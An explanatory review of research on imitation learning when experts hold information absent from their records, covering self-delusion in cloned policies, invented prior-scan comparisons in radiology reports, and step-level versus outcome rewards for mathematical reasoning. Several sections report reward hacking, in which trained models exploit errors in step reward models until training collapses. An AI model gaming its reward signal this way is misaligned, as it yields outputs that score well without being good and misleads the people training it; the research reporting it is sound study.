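Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, reduce the problem to a game with two boxes. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. Somebody tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not the tip.

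A clone trained on these records gets no tip when it plays. The expert opened each box half the time, so the clone does the same and finds the prize in half its games, which is the best anyone could do without the tip. But every game in the records ended with a prize, so the clone predicts a prize with certainty after opening either box.

To see where the certainty comes from, write θ for the box that holds the prize, a for the box somebody opens, and o = +1 for finding the prize. The game has three rules:

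- P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2
- P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise, because the expert always opens the right box
- P(o = +1 | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

Now suppose the expert opens box 1. The probability of finding the prize follows in three steps, the second of which is Bayes' rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

- P(a = 1) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2
- P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) × P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1
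- P(o = +1 | a = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

The expert's choice reveals where the prize is. The clone's choice is a coin toss and reveals nothing, so it counts as an intervention, do(a), and leaves the probability of θ where it was:

- P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2
- P(o = +1 | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call the clone's mistake *self-delusion*, because the clone treats its own action as evidence about the world. The second calculation would correct the clone's confidence, but the clone would still find the frog half the time.

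The records alone do not show which calculation is right. A different game, in which the host waits for the player to choose a box and then puts the prize in it, would produce the same records, and there the clone's certainty would be justified. To tell the two games apart, somebody has to know whether the prize was in place before the choice.

When a game lasts several rounds, self-delusion also leads to worse actions. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator that does not know the best arm might pull arm 3 first and win nothing. The loss should lower the probability that arm 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. But if the imitator treats its own pull as the expert's, the probability rises to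 33%, because the expert's choice would be stronger evidence for arm 3 than one loss is against it.

In one run, an imitator of this kind pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm won only five times and another arm was better. Only one of three such runs settled on the best arm, compared with all three runs that treated the imitator's pulls as interventions.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied a similar machine for longer. At some settings, the clone was still pulling its first, random choice after 2,000 rounds, while at others it matched the expert. A small change in the settings could switch the outcome. They point out that developers of driving programs had seen the same copycat problem in steering, braking and acceleration.

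### When a learner can do without the missing fact

Private information does not always matter. If a driver chooses between two equally good routes based on the song on the radio, a learner can copy the driver without hearing it. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives an exact test of whether such information matters for a single decision.

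The test uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, including causes that the records omit. It removes every arrow that leaves the expert's action, so any path that still connects the action to the result runs through something else, such as a shared cause. If the learner can see variables that block all these paths, it can match the expert's results by copying how the expert acted given those variables. If it can't see such variables, no policy is guaranteed to match the expert in every situation that fits the diagram.

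Their example uses drones that film a highway from above. The recordings show the positions and speeds of the cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also watches. The light affects both what the driver does and whether it is the right thing to do, and nothing in the recordings lets a learner account for this influence. In a simple numerical version, the driver always scores 1, while a clone that reproduces the recorded probabilities perfectly scores 0.5.

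The test assumes that the diagram is correct, that the expert performs well, and that there is enough data to know the recorded probabilities exactly. Zhang and colleagues also show that these probabilities sometimes make imitation possible when the diagram alone does not.

Other inputs can make up for a missing one. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021), a driver reacts to horns from cars behind and to the side, but the learner has no microphone. If its cameras cover every direction, it can work out from the traffic when a horn would sound and drive as well as the person. Without the side cameras, its score falls from 1 to 0.5. The paper extends the test to sequences of decisions, where a later action can sometimes make an earlier mistake harmless.

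Imitation becomes harder if the hidden fact was more or less common in the records than it will be when the learner acts. Suppose a caregiver always dresses a patient's injured arm first. The records show that the left arm was dressed first in 70% of cases, but they don't mention injuries. If 70% of those patients had injured their left arm, the records fit the rule "injured arm first". If only 30% had, the records fit "healthy arm first" equally well. A robot that can see the injury, but doesn't know how common left-arm injuries were in the records, cannot tell the best rule from the worst.

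Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this can happen when the hidden fact affects what counts as a good result but not how the situation develops. If the fact affects how the situation develops but not what counts as a good result, a learner can succeed by reproducing the expert's overall mix of situations and actions, but only if the records include every kind of case the learner will meet.

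Rewards remove the ambiguity, since a few scored attempts at dressing patients would show which rule is better. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that a learner with access to rewards can still use the incomplete records and reach an optimal policy, even if nobody knows how common each kind of case was. Their method changes how often it samples each demonstration so that the sample resembles the cases the learner is meeting.

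### Finding out by acting

A learner can sometimes discover the missing fact for itself. If the box game allowed a second try, a frog in box 1 would show that the prize is in box 2. Swamy and colleagues proved that a learner trained by acting can eventually match the expert in this way if the hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode, its effects sooner or later reveal it, and the learner can recover from its early mistakes.

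Their guarantee covers only the average score over a very long run, where early mistakes have almost no effect. That is acceptable for a gambling machine, but a program that decides whether to send a patient home may not get a second try.

In one experiment, a simulated robot had to run at a target speed that only the expert knew. The learner could see whether it was running too fast or too slowly, which is enough to find the speed by adjusting. An ordinary clone performed worse when it was also given the last five steps of history. A learner trained with DAgger, in which the expert corrects the learner's own attempts, did not decline sharply with the history, and with enough time it predicted the expert's actions better than it did without it.

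Ortega and colleagues recommend similar corrections from an expert who knows the hidden fact. They point out that DAgger was originally meant to handle unfamiliar situations, and that a clone needs it less the better it predicts the expert. But when the expert has private information, the clone still needs the corrections, however good the model is.

The environment can sometimes correct the learner without an expert. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct position in every game, while the correct positions of the other five changed from game to game. The experts knew the code each time, so their games always ended with an open lock. A small transformer trained on these games learned to predict that the lock would open after its own moves too.

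The researchers then trained it further on its own games, with the failed games labeled as failures. A measure of its delusion, where 0 means none, fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The extra training corrected the model's expectations but did not give it the code for the next game.

### Influences that the expert did not see either

Experts know about some of the influences that their records omit, but other influences are unknown even to them. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) illustrates both kinds with airline tickets. The staff who set profit margins know about seasons and special events, which the records omit. Operating costs also affect the final price, but the staff don't know the current costs when they set the margin.

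A learner should try to infer the season, because it was part of the staff's judgment, but should not imitate the effect of the costs. If costs stay high for two weeks, prices will be high both weeks, and a clone may learn to charge more whenever last week's price was high, although the staff had no such rule.

Shao and colleagues propose a method that uses records from before the current change in costs. These records help predict today's situation but are unrelated to today's costs, so a pattern that links them to today's price is more likely to come from the staff's policy. In effect, the method trains on situations predicted from the older records instead of those distorted by the costs.

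In a simulation of ticket pricing, this method came closest to the expert's performance, while ordinary clones did little better than acting at random. When the cost changes lasted 20 steps instead of one, it had almost no advantage over a method that ignored seasons and events, because records that old revealed little about the current season.

The method needs neither new demonstrations nor an expert to question, but it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the unknown influence is an added term in the expert's action, and that its effect fades within a known number of steps. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that data generally cannot confirm this number, and warn that the method does not suit some fields, especially healthcare.

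### Radiology reports that mention earlier scans

Radiologists often compare a new chest X-ray with the patient's earlier ones and write that something is "unchanged" or "worse". Many systems that draft such reports train on pairs of one image and one report, and learn to write these comparisons without access to the earlier scans.

Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched a large public collection of reports, MIMIC-CXR, for 18 words associated with comparison and found at least one in 76.3% of them. This overstates the share that refer to earlier scans, since "emphysematous changes", for example, describes damaged lungs rather than a change between scans.

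Invented comparisons can mislead doctors. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, give the example of a report that calls a collapsed lung "new from prior exam". If a machine writes this without having seen an earlier exam, a doctor may still conclude that the lung collapsed recently. A comparison can also replace useful information. A doctor who reads that the heart's size is "unchanged" cannot tell from this whether it is normal.

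Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, found invented references to earlier scans in 43.0% of the reports that their model, RadTex, generated. When they deleted sentences with such references from the training reports and retrained the model, the invented references fell by 99.8% and a measure of clinical accuracy fell by 4.0%. Some loss is understandable, because deleting a sentence such as "the fluid has decreased since the prior scan" also removes the information that there is fluid.

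The 99.8% is probably too favorable. The researchers used the same phrase-matching software to delete sentences and to count the comparisons that remained, so it could not count the kinds it had failed to delete. A sample report from the final model still describes the outline of the central chest as "stable in appearance".

Rewriting the sentences preserves more information than deleting them, but can be difficult. Ramesh and colleagues told their annotators to replace "heart size is stable" with a description of the heart's current state. The original sentence doesn't contain that description, so someone has to find it elsewhere in the report or look at the image.

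Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, tried to correct a model that had already learned to make comparisons with earlier scans it could not see. They had GPT-4 remove these comparisons from about 20,000 reports, then trained the model to raise the probability of each edited report relative to the original. This reduced the number of lines that mentioned earlier scans by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8.

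The model's scores for clinical accuracy held steady. GPT-4 had missed about 40% of the references, so the edited reports still contained some comparisons. But the pairs also showed the model what to avoid, which good examples alone do not.

All these methods remove comparisons that doctors find useful. Kang and colleagues instead gave their models the information the radiologist had, including up to two earlier studies and the reason for the scan. Invented comparisons fell by 12.2% in the section that describes the image and by 18.0% in the section that interprets it. Deletion reduced them much more, but these models could still make real comparisons when a patient had earlier scans.

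Models that write radiology reports still invent comparisons with earlier exams. *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce these by adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes, without retraining it. The method lowered the paper's score for the probability of invented comparisons from 0.2373 to 0.1889, or by about a fifth.

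### Whether imitation teaches language models to guess

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. One proposed cause is that people write the training answers using facts the model lacks, so the model learns to answer as if it had such facts.

Suppose a model can't tell which of four researchers wrote a paper, but the experts' answers in its training data always name the right one. The model gets its lowest average loss, about 1.39, by giving each name a probability of 0.25. If it instead gives 0.2 to each name and 0.2 to "I don't know", the loss rises to about 1.61. Because the experts never wrote "I don't know", training pushes the probability of that answer toward zero.

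Self-delusion can then make the guess worse. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model that can't determine who wrote a paper picks "Maxwell" at random. The name then becomes part of the model's input. In the training data, a name at that point usually came from somebody who knew the author, so the model treats it as reliable and continues as if Maxwell had written the paper.

Treating the name as an intervention would stop the model from taking its own guess as evidence, but the model would still guess, just as the corrected clone still opens the wrong box half the time.

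The radiology experiments are good evidence that imitation can cause guessing. The researchers knew which fact was missing, and when Quigley and colleagues removed the sentences that depended on it, the matching invented claims nearly disappeared. The padlock experiment supports the idea of self-delusion, but it used a small model and an artificial game. Douglas and colleagues suggest a connection between self-delusion and hallucination in language models but leave testing it to later work.

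It is harder to tell how much of a general chatbot's hallucination comes from imitation. A radiology model that receives one image certainly lacks the earlier scan, but someone who writes an answer for a chatbot usually can't tell whether the model has already learned the fact from other text. The answer teaches the model to use what it has learned if it has the fact, and to guess if it doesn't. Ortega and colleagues also expect self-delusion to matter little when the input reveals most of what the author knew.

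Besides imitation, the rewards used in training can also lead a model to guess, depending on how they treat wrong answers. If a developer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.25 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, the same guess averages −0.5, so admitting ignorance is better.

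### Why more of the same records do not help

A million more games by the expert would all end with a prize, so they would only reinforce the clone's mistaken prediction. Ortega and colleagues argue that the problem would remain even if the records contained every possible sequence of actions and results. If the learner opens box 1 during training but the expert opened box 2 in the recorded game, the record cannot show what the learner would have found. Switching to a game in which the expert opened box 1 does not help, because in that game the prize was in box 1.

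Text written by models can make the problem worse if it ends up on the web and then in the next model's training data, where a model's guesses look like statements by people who knew the answer. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining on such text will only confirm the model's delusions. The padlock model benefited from its own games because the researchers had labeled the failures, which added information missing from the experts' games.

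The most direct remedy is to record what the expert knew. If the records of the box game included the tip, a learner that also received tips could follow them, and a learner that received none could at least calculate that its chance of success was one half. Missing reasoning is a different problem, because a reader who has all the facts may be able to reconstruct the steps, whereas a learner without the tip cannot deduce which box somebody pointed to.

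If nobody recorded the information, the learner has to act and learn from an expert's corrections or from rewards. This works well for slot machines and padlocks, where mistakes do little harm. In a hospital, it is usually safer to improve the record. If someone on the ward phones the radiologist to say that a needle has gone into a patient's chest, somebody can add this to the scan request, where a model can read it too.

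## Step-by-step marking of mathematical solutions

A mathematics problem usually states every fact the solver needs, whereas a chest X-ray does not show the phone call from the ward. A finished solution mainly leaves out reasoning, such as failed approaches and the solver's checks. Experts would be slow to write all this down, and the surgeons' interviews suggest they would still leave things out. Marking somebody else's work is easier, so researchers have had a model write the solutions and asked people to judge each line.

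Feedback on each intermediate step of a solution is called *process supervision*, and feedback on only the final result is called *outcome supervision*. A teacher who marks every line of a pupil's working gives the first kind, while one who only checks the final answer against an answer key gives the second.

### How people marked 800,000 steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had a version of GPT-4 solve problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style questions with known answers. The model wrote one step per line, and people gave each step one of three labels:

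- *positive*: the step is correct, reasonable and makes progress towards the solution;
- *neutral*: the step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress;
- *negative*: anything else.

The labelers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one method. Before starting the main task, the labelers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions.

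The resulting training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For nearly all of it, labelers stopped at the first negative step. If a ten-step solution is wrong, checking it against the answer key shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while the labels also show where the first mistake is. If the solution is right throughout, the two kinds of feedback give the same information.

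The team mostly showed labelers solutions that reached a wrong answer but were rated highly by its current reward model, since the model must have scored at least one step in each wrongly. As a result, only 14% of the labeled solutions ended in the right answer, although 73% of the labeled steps were correct. DAgger similarly has the expert label situations that the learner's own errors produced.

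### From step labels to one score

The team then trained GPT-4 further as a reward model that predicts the label after each step. The loss is the same as in behavioral cloning, with the person's label in place of the expert's action. Given a new solution with n steps, the reward model estimates the probability p that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

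If ten steps score 0.95 each, multiplying the scores gives about 0.60. If one of them drops to 0.2, the product falls to 0.13. One mistake can ruin a solution, but the average would fall only from 0.95 to about 0.88. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives a longer example. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being correct, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all are correct is only about 37%.

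Multiplying the step probabilities penalizes long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.95 each score only 0.36. Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step probability as the score. This solved 77.6% of test problems, about the same as the 78.2% solved with multiplication.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

The model that wrote the solutions was not trained on the labels. It wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems held back from training, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The chosen solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems. A reward model trained only on final answers did worse, only slightly better than picking the most common answer. The step-trained model's advantage grew with the number of solutions it could choose from.

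This comparison was uneven because the two models had trained on different sets of solutions. The outcome-trained model's set was about ten times larger, but it was a random sample rather than a selection of convincing mistakes. A fair test with human labelers would have cost too much, so the team used its large step-trained model to label solutions for much smaller reward models. These smaller models trained on the same solutions and differed only in the feedback they received. Step labels gave better results than final answers at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

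Grading against an answer key counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. To separate the effect of this mislabeling from the effect of having only one label per solution, the team trained a third set of reward models on whole-solution labels that were "correct" only if the large model had judged every step to be correct. These reward models did better than those trained on the answer key but worse than those trained on step labels, so knowing where the mistake was also helped. Because the labels came from a model, the experiment supports step labels in general more than it measures the value of human ones.

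The team used the same setup to estimate how much it helps to choose informative solutions to label. Labeling mostly convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling random ones. This estimate comes from the slopes of fitted lines, and the model trained on the largest selected set fell slightly below its line. Updating the model that selected solutions during the process should have helped further, but training became unstable and the results did not improve.

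Some MATH test problems had probably appeared online and in GPT-4's training data, so the team also used questions from exams released after that data was collected. Each question had 100 solutions to choose from.

| Exam (number of questions) | Reward model trained on step labels | Reward model trained on final answers | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus (45) | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
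| AP Chemistry (60) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics (45) | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (84) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All (234) | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

*Share of questions answered correctly. AP exams are college-level tests for American school students, and the AMC exams are mathematics competitions.*

On all three AP exams, the outcome-trained reward model did worse than choosing the most common answer. It may have learned features that accompanied right answers to MATH problems but were less reliable signs of a right answer elsewhere, as the X-ray network did with chest drains. The step-trained model did best on every exam, including chemistry and physics, although its labels covered only mathematics.

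### Right answers from wrong steps

A year earlier, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind had found a much smaller difference in accuracy (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022). They used GSM8K, a collection of word problems for schoolchildren. One model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. Another was given only five such solutions, then trained on its own attempts that reached the right answer. The first got 22.3% of final answers wrong and the second 23.5%, although the second needed only a few tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds.

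The two models differed more in their reasoning. People checked solutions with correct final answers and found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the imitating model's solutions and 19.8% of the other model's. In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question asks how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12.

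The error rates are uncertain because the checkers often disagreed. The 19.8% rate falls to 7.9% if an error counts only when both checkers found it, and rises to 31.7% if one checker is enough.

That experiment compared copying people's solutions with learning from results, but another is closer to the OpenAI study. Uesato and colleagues used two reward models to choose among the imitating model's solutions, one trained on final answers and the other on people's judgments of individual steps. With the first, 14.8% of final answers were wrong, and 4.4% of right answers had faulty reasoning. With the second, the figures were 14.1% and 3.5%. So the reward model trained only on final answers also removed most of the faulty reasoning. Its judgments of steps agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). The researchers suggest that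 recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

Lightman and colleagues think the two studies got different results because they used different amounts of data. DeepMind had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, and in OpenAI's results, too, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. This is plausible, though the problems also differed in difficulty. In a short calculation, a wrong step nearly always leads to a wrong answer, so the answer is good evidence of whether the steps are right.

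### What the labels leave out

The labelers in both studies judged steps that a model had written. They did not record how an expert finds a solution. PRM800K therefore contains a great deal of information about one part of judgment, the standards of evaluation, and little about the others. Its many rejected options are the model's mistakes, not ideas that a mathematician would have considered and dropped.

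A reward model of this kind only ranks solutions that another model generates, so it can't supply a correct one if the generator never finds it. One of the test problems was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which requires applying several trigonometric identities in an order that is hard to guess. GPT-4 succeeded in about 0.1% of its attempts, or roughly two in 1,860, and the reward model ranked a correct solution first.

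For a brief early phase, the project collected something closer to demonstrations. Labelers marked several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. The solution then continued from a random positive step, or from a neutral one if no step was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which shows that a solver can keep taking reasonable steps without getting closer to the answer. The researchers dropped this format, which accounts for only about 5% of the labels.

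Suppose the task is to factor x⁴ + 4. One solver notes that the expression is positive for every real x. Another rewrites it as (x² + 2)² − (2x)², a difference of two squares, which gives (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2). Both steps are correct, but only the second requires an idea. They would get the same label if steps were marked only as correct or incorrect. The positive and neutral labels in PRM800K could separate them, yet the team got its best result by counting neutral steps as positive when it scored solutions. Counting them as negative gave 77.4%, so the distinction made little difference to choosing among complete solutions. It would matter more to someone halfway through a problem who is deciding what to try next.

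We can measure how promising a partial solution is by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. If the model succeeds in 20% of attempts before the second solver's step and 80% after it, the step's *advantage* is the gain of 60 percentage points. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that advantages calculated from any policy can serve as ideal step rewards, whereas the chance of success after each step can mislead. A model rewarded for that chance could earn more by adding steps that make no progress once success is already likely.

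But the measure describes how promising a step is for the model that continues the solution. An expert might value a step that this model cannot use. The model may also recover from a wrong step and reach the right answer, so a high chance of success does not prove that the step was valid.

The labels also end at the first mistake, so they contain almost nothing about how a solver notices and repairs one. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, point out that newer models often do this. Their reward model estimates two probabilities for each step: b, that it breaks a sound solution, and r, that it repairs a broken one. If v is the probability that the solution was sound before the step, the probability afterwards is

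v′ = v(1 − b) + (1 − v)r

Suppose v is 0.95 and the next step is probably wrong, with b = 0.8 and r = 0. The probability v then falls to 0.19. If the step after that corrects the error, with b = 0.05 and r = 0.9, v rises to 0.91. A product of step probabilities could never recover like this. Fixing r at zero made the reward model do worse in all four kinds of test.

### Learning from results alone

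Outcome supervision had succeeded in games before these studies. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at Go, had learned partly by predicting human experts' moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played against itself. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, it beat AlphaGo 100–0. Its developers also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one, but lost to it.

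Matching experts and playing well were therefore different goals, and the self-taught program needed only the result of each game. It learned from those results to estimate who was ahead in any position, a kind of judgment about promising moves that correct/incorrect labels lack. But Go has exact rules, so a computer can play and score millions of games without human help.

Mathematics with known answers comes close to this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions in that stage. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. In mathematics, a program gave a reward for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Training then compared each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

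advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the format rewards are equal, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Here the advantage applies to the whole answer, so every token gets the same credit, including those in any detours. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

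During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also solved 95.9% of the 500 MATH problems that the OpenAI team had held back, with one attempt at each instead of a choice among 1,860. These results show that a model can become very accurate at such problems without step labels. They don't show that training on outcomes works better than training on step labels, because R1-Zero started from a different and later model.

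The model also began to check its work and try alternative approaches more often. The DeepSeek team argues that solutions written by people often omit reflection and verification, so training on them first could hold a model back. On this view, a model can find effective reasoning through trial and error, so experts don't have to supply what their solutions leave out. But R1-Zero's base model had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages in its training data contained answers by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened habits the model had already picked up from such text.

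Reasoning can also work without resembling an expert's. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, the team added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly lowered performance.

### DeepSeek's objections to step rewards

DeepSeek avoided neural networks for rewarding reasoning, whether for judging individual steps or whole answers. The team had seen models engage in *reward hacking*, finding outputs that such networks scored highly but that weren't good. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing power. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, lists two further reasons from the team's account: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate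 step is correct.

Later experiments support the worry about hacking. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues trained a step reward model on PRM800K's human labels, then used it as the only reward for training another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training collapsed in fewer than 50 rounds. In the OpenAI study, the reward model only chose among solutions that GPT-4 had already written, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model to exploit the reward model's errors, as happened with the simulated robots.

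The same experiments show that step rewards can work. The team trained a second reward model on the same solutions without the human labels, using a language model to estimate where the first mistake most likely was. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with this reward model, showed no sign of hacking and finished slightly ahead of a version rewarded for correct final answers. A more general model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to exploit both reward models. The researchers have not fully explained why the reward model without human labels worked better.

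Step rewards can also help where final answers provide no signal. Gan and colleagues used them only for questions on which every attempt failed. With a reward model trained on human step labels alone, average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 59.0%, about the same as before training (59.2%). Rewarding final answers alone raised accuracy to 63.0%, and adding step rewards from their own model, which learned from both kinds of label, raised it to 65.4%.

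### How much an outcome reveals about a step

A final answer is one piece of feedback on a long chain of steps, so it seems that learning from it should take far more data. Jia and colleagues proved that this is not always so. Suppose a learner has N solutions of H steps each, with only a total score for each solution. If it uses these to estimate a reward for every step, then with high probability its error in predicting how well a new policy will do is at most about

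H^(3/2) × √(C × L / N)

Here L grows slowly with the number of possible reward functions, and C measures coverage. C is the largest ratio, across all situations and steps, of how often the new policy reaches a situation and takes a particular step to how often this happens in the data. If the new policy does something 10% of the time and the data contain it 0.1% of the time, C is at least 100, and the learner needs at least 100 times as much data as it would with a C of 1. If the data never contain it, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

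So outcome supervision is not inherently much harder to learn from than step-by-step marking, provided the data cover the steps that the new policy will take. The proof requires good coverage of individual steps, not of whole solutions. This is a much weaker requirement if different solutions pass through the same situations, but in text they may not. If the situation is everything written so far, two solutions that differ in their first line never share a situation afterwards, even if they contain the same mathematics.

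Emadi analyzes a case in which coverage worsens exponentially as the chain gets longer. If each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one, little of that difference remains in the final result. Emadi's example is a factory process with 50 stages and 10,000 finished wafers to test. If each stage preserves at most 85% of the signal, final tests can reveal the quality of only about the last 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one inspection partway through. If each stage preserves 90%, the limit is about 72 stages and final tests are enough.

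The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about coverage. For short school problems, final answers probably contain enough information about the steps. A very long proof may need checks in the middle, but not at every line.

### Step verdicts learned from final answers

Several groups have used outcome labels to train models that mark steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had a small language model examine a solution in writing, mark each step and then predict whether the final answer was right. The model earned a reward only for this prediction. Careful checking of the steps should lead to better predictions, so rewarding the predictions should also strengthen the checking.

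The researchers tested the method on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first mistake in a solution or recognize that there is none. The score combines its accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. Training on 3,200 labeled solutions raised the model's score from 60.3 to 85.2. A model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5, but it was older and gave scores without writing out its reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the labels. In a more informative test of the method, the researchers removed the written examination from a similar model, and training raised its score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

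Fan and colleagues also worked out when the method should succeed. In bits, the information about the steps that the written examination must contain is at least

(uncertainty about the outcome before the examination) − (uncertainty due to wrong predictions) − (uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the correctness of every step is known)

Suppose the two possible outcomes seem equally likely before the examination, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the model then predicts the outcome with 5% error, which leaves about 0.29 bits. If the steps fully determine the outcome, the examination must contain at least 0.71 bits of information about the steps. If knowing the steps would still leave half a bit of uncertainty about the outcome, the minimum falls to 0.21 bits.

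The method can fail if the model learns a shortcut. One older model's marks for individual steps improved at first and then got worse. Its outcome predictions kept improving, so checking only those would have missed the decline.

Human step labels may still help to locate mistakes. Gan and colleagues trained their reward model on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of outcome labels. Without the human labels, it was almost as good at choosing among finished solutions (74.2% against 74.4%), but its ProcessBench score fell from 65.8 to 56.2. Gadetsky and colleagues found that a reward model trained without labels chose among eight solutions as well as models trained with them. That test could hardly have shown a difference, though, since all ten models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%.

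All these methods suit mathematics unusually well, because whether the steps are correct nearly determines whether the answer is. Fan and colleagues also tried their method on records of AI agents that search the web and use software. Accuracy at finding the first bad step rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average, to between 45% and 49%. An agent may fail because it never looked something up, and then no line in the record is clearly wrong. A person marking the record step by step would have the same difficulty. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that open-ended tasks such as creative writing often have no automatic check of the outcome either.

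## Reconstructing the reasoning behind finished texts

Answer keys and marked steps require somebody to check the work. Most expert writing comes with neither, but there is a great deal of it, and a careful reader can often work out steps that the writer skipped. Researchers have tried to make language models do this. One approach has a model write the reasoning that might lie behind a text, then trains on the reasoning and the text together. Another gives the model only an expert's answers and rewards it for reasoning its way to similar ones.

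### Writing the missing thoughts into the text

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) treats a written text as the short result of a longer line of thought that nobody recorded. The paper's example is a remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that GPT-4 is "humanity's butterfly". To understand it, a reader has to know that GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of human writing and see how this resembles a caterpillar turning its food into a butterfly.

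An ordinary language model learns the probability of the text alone, p(X). Ruan and colleagues train a model on the thought and the text together:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) × p(X | Z)

They also train it to work backwards from a text to a thought that could have produced it, which they write as q(Z | X). This *latent thought* is in ordinary language, so a single language model can learn both tasks. Software first cuts each web page into passages of about eight sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reads each passage and the text before it, then writes out the background knowledge and reasoning that the passage omits. About half the time, the thought goes before its passage in the training data, so the model being trained learns to reason before writing. Otherwise the thought goes after the passage, so the model learns to infer thoughts from text.

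The team tested the method on TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion adjustable values. Each version trained on 8 billion tokens in total, and all but one version drew on the same 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages.

| Training material | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated about 16 times | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| New pages throughout, with no repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
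| Paraphrases of the pages | 11.1% | 12.4% |
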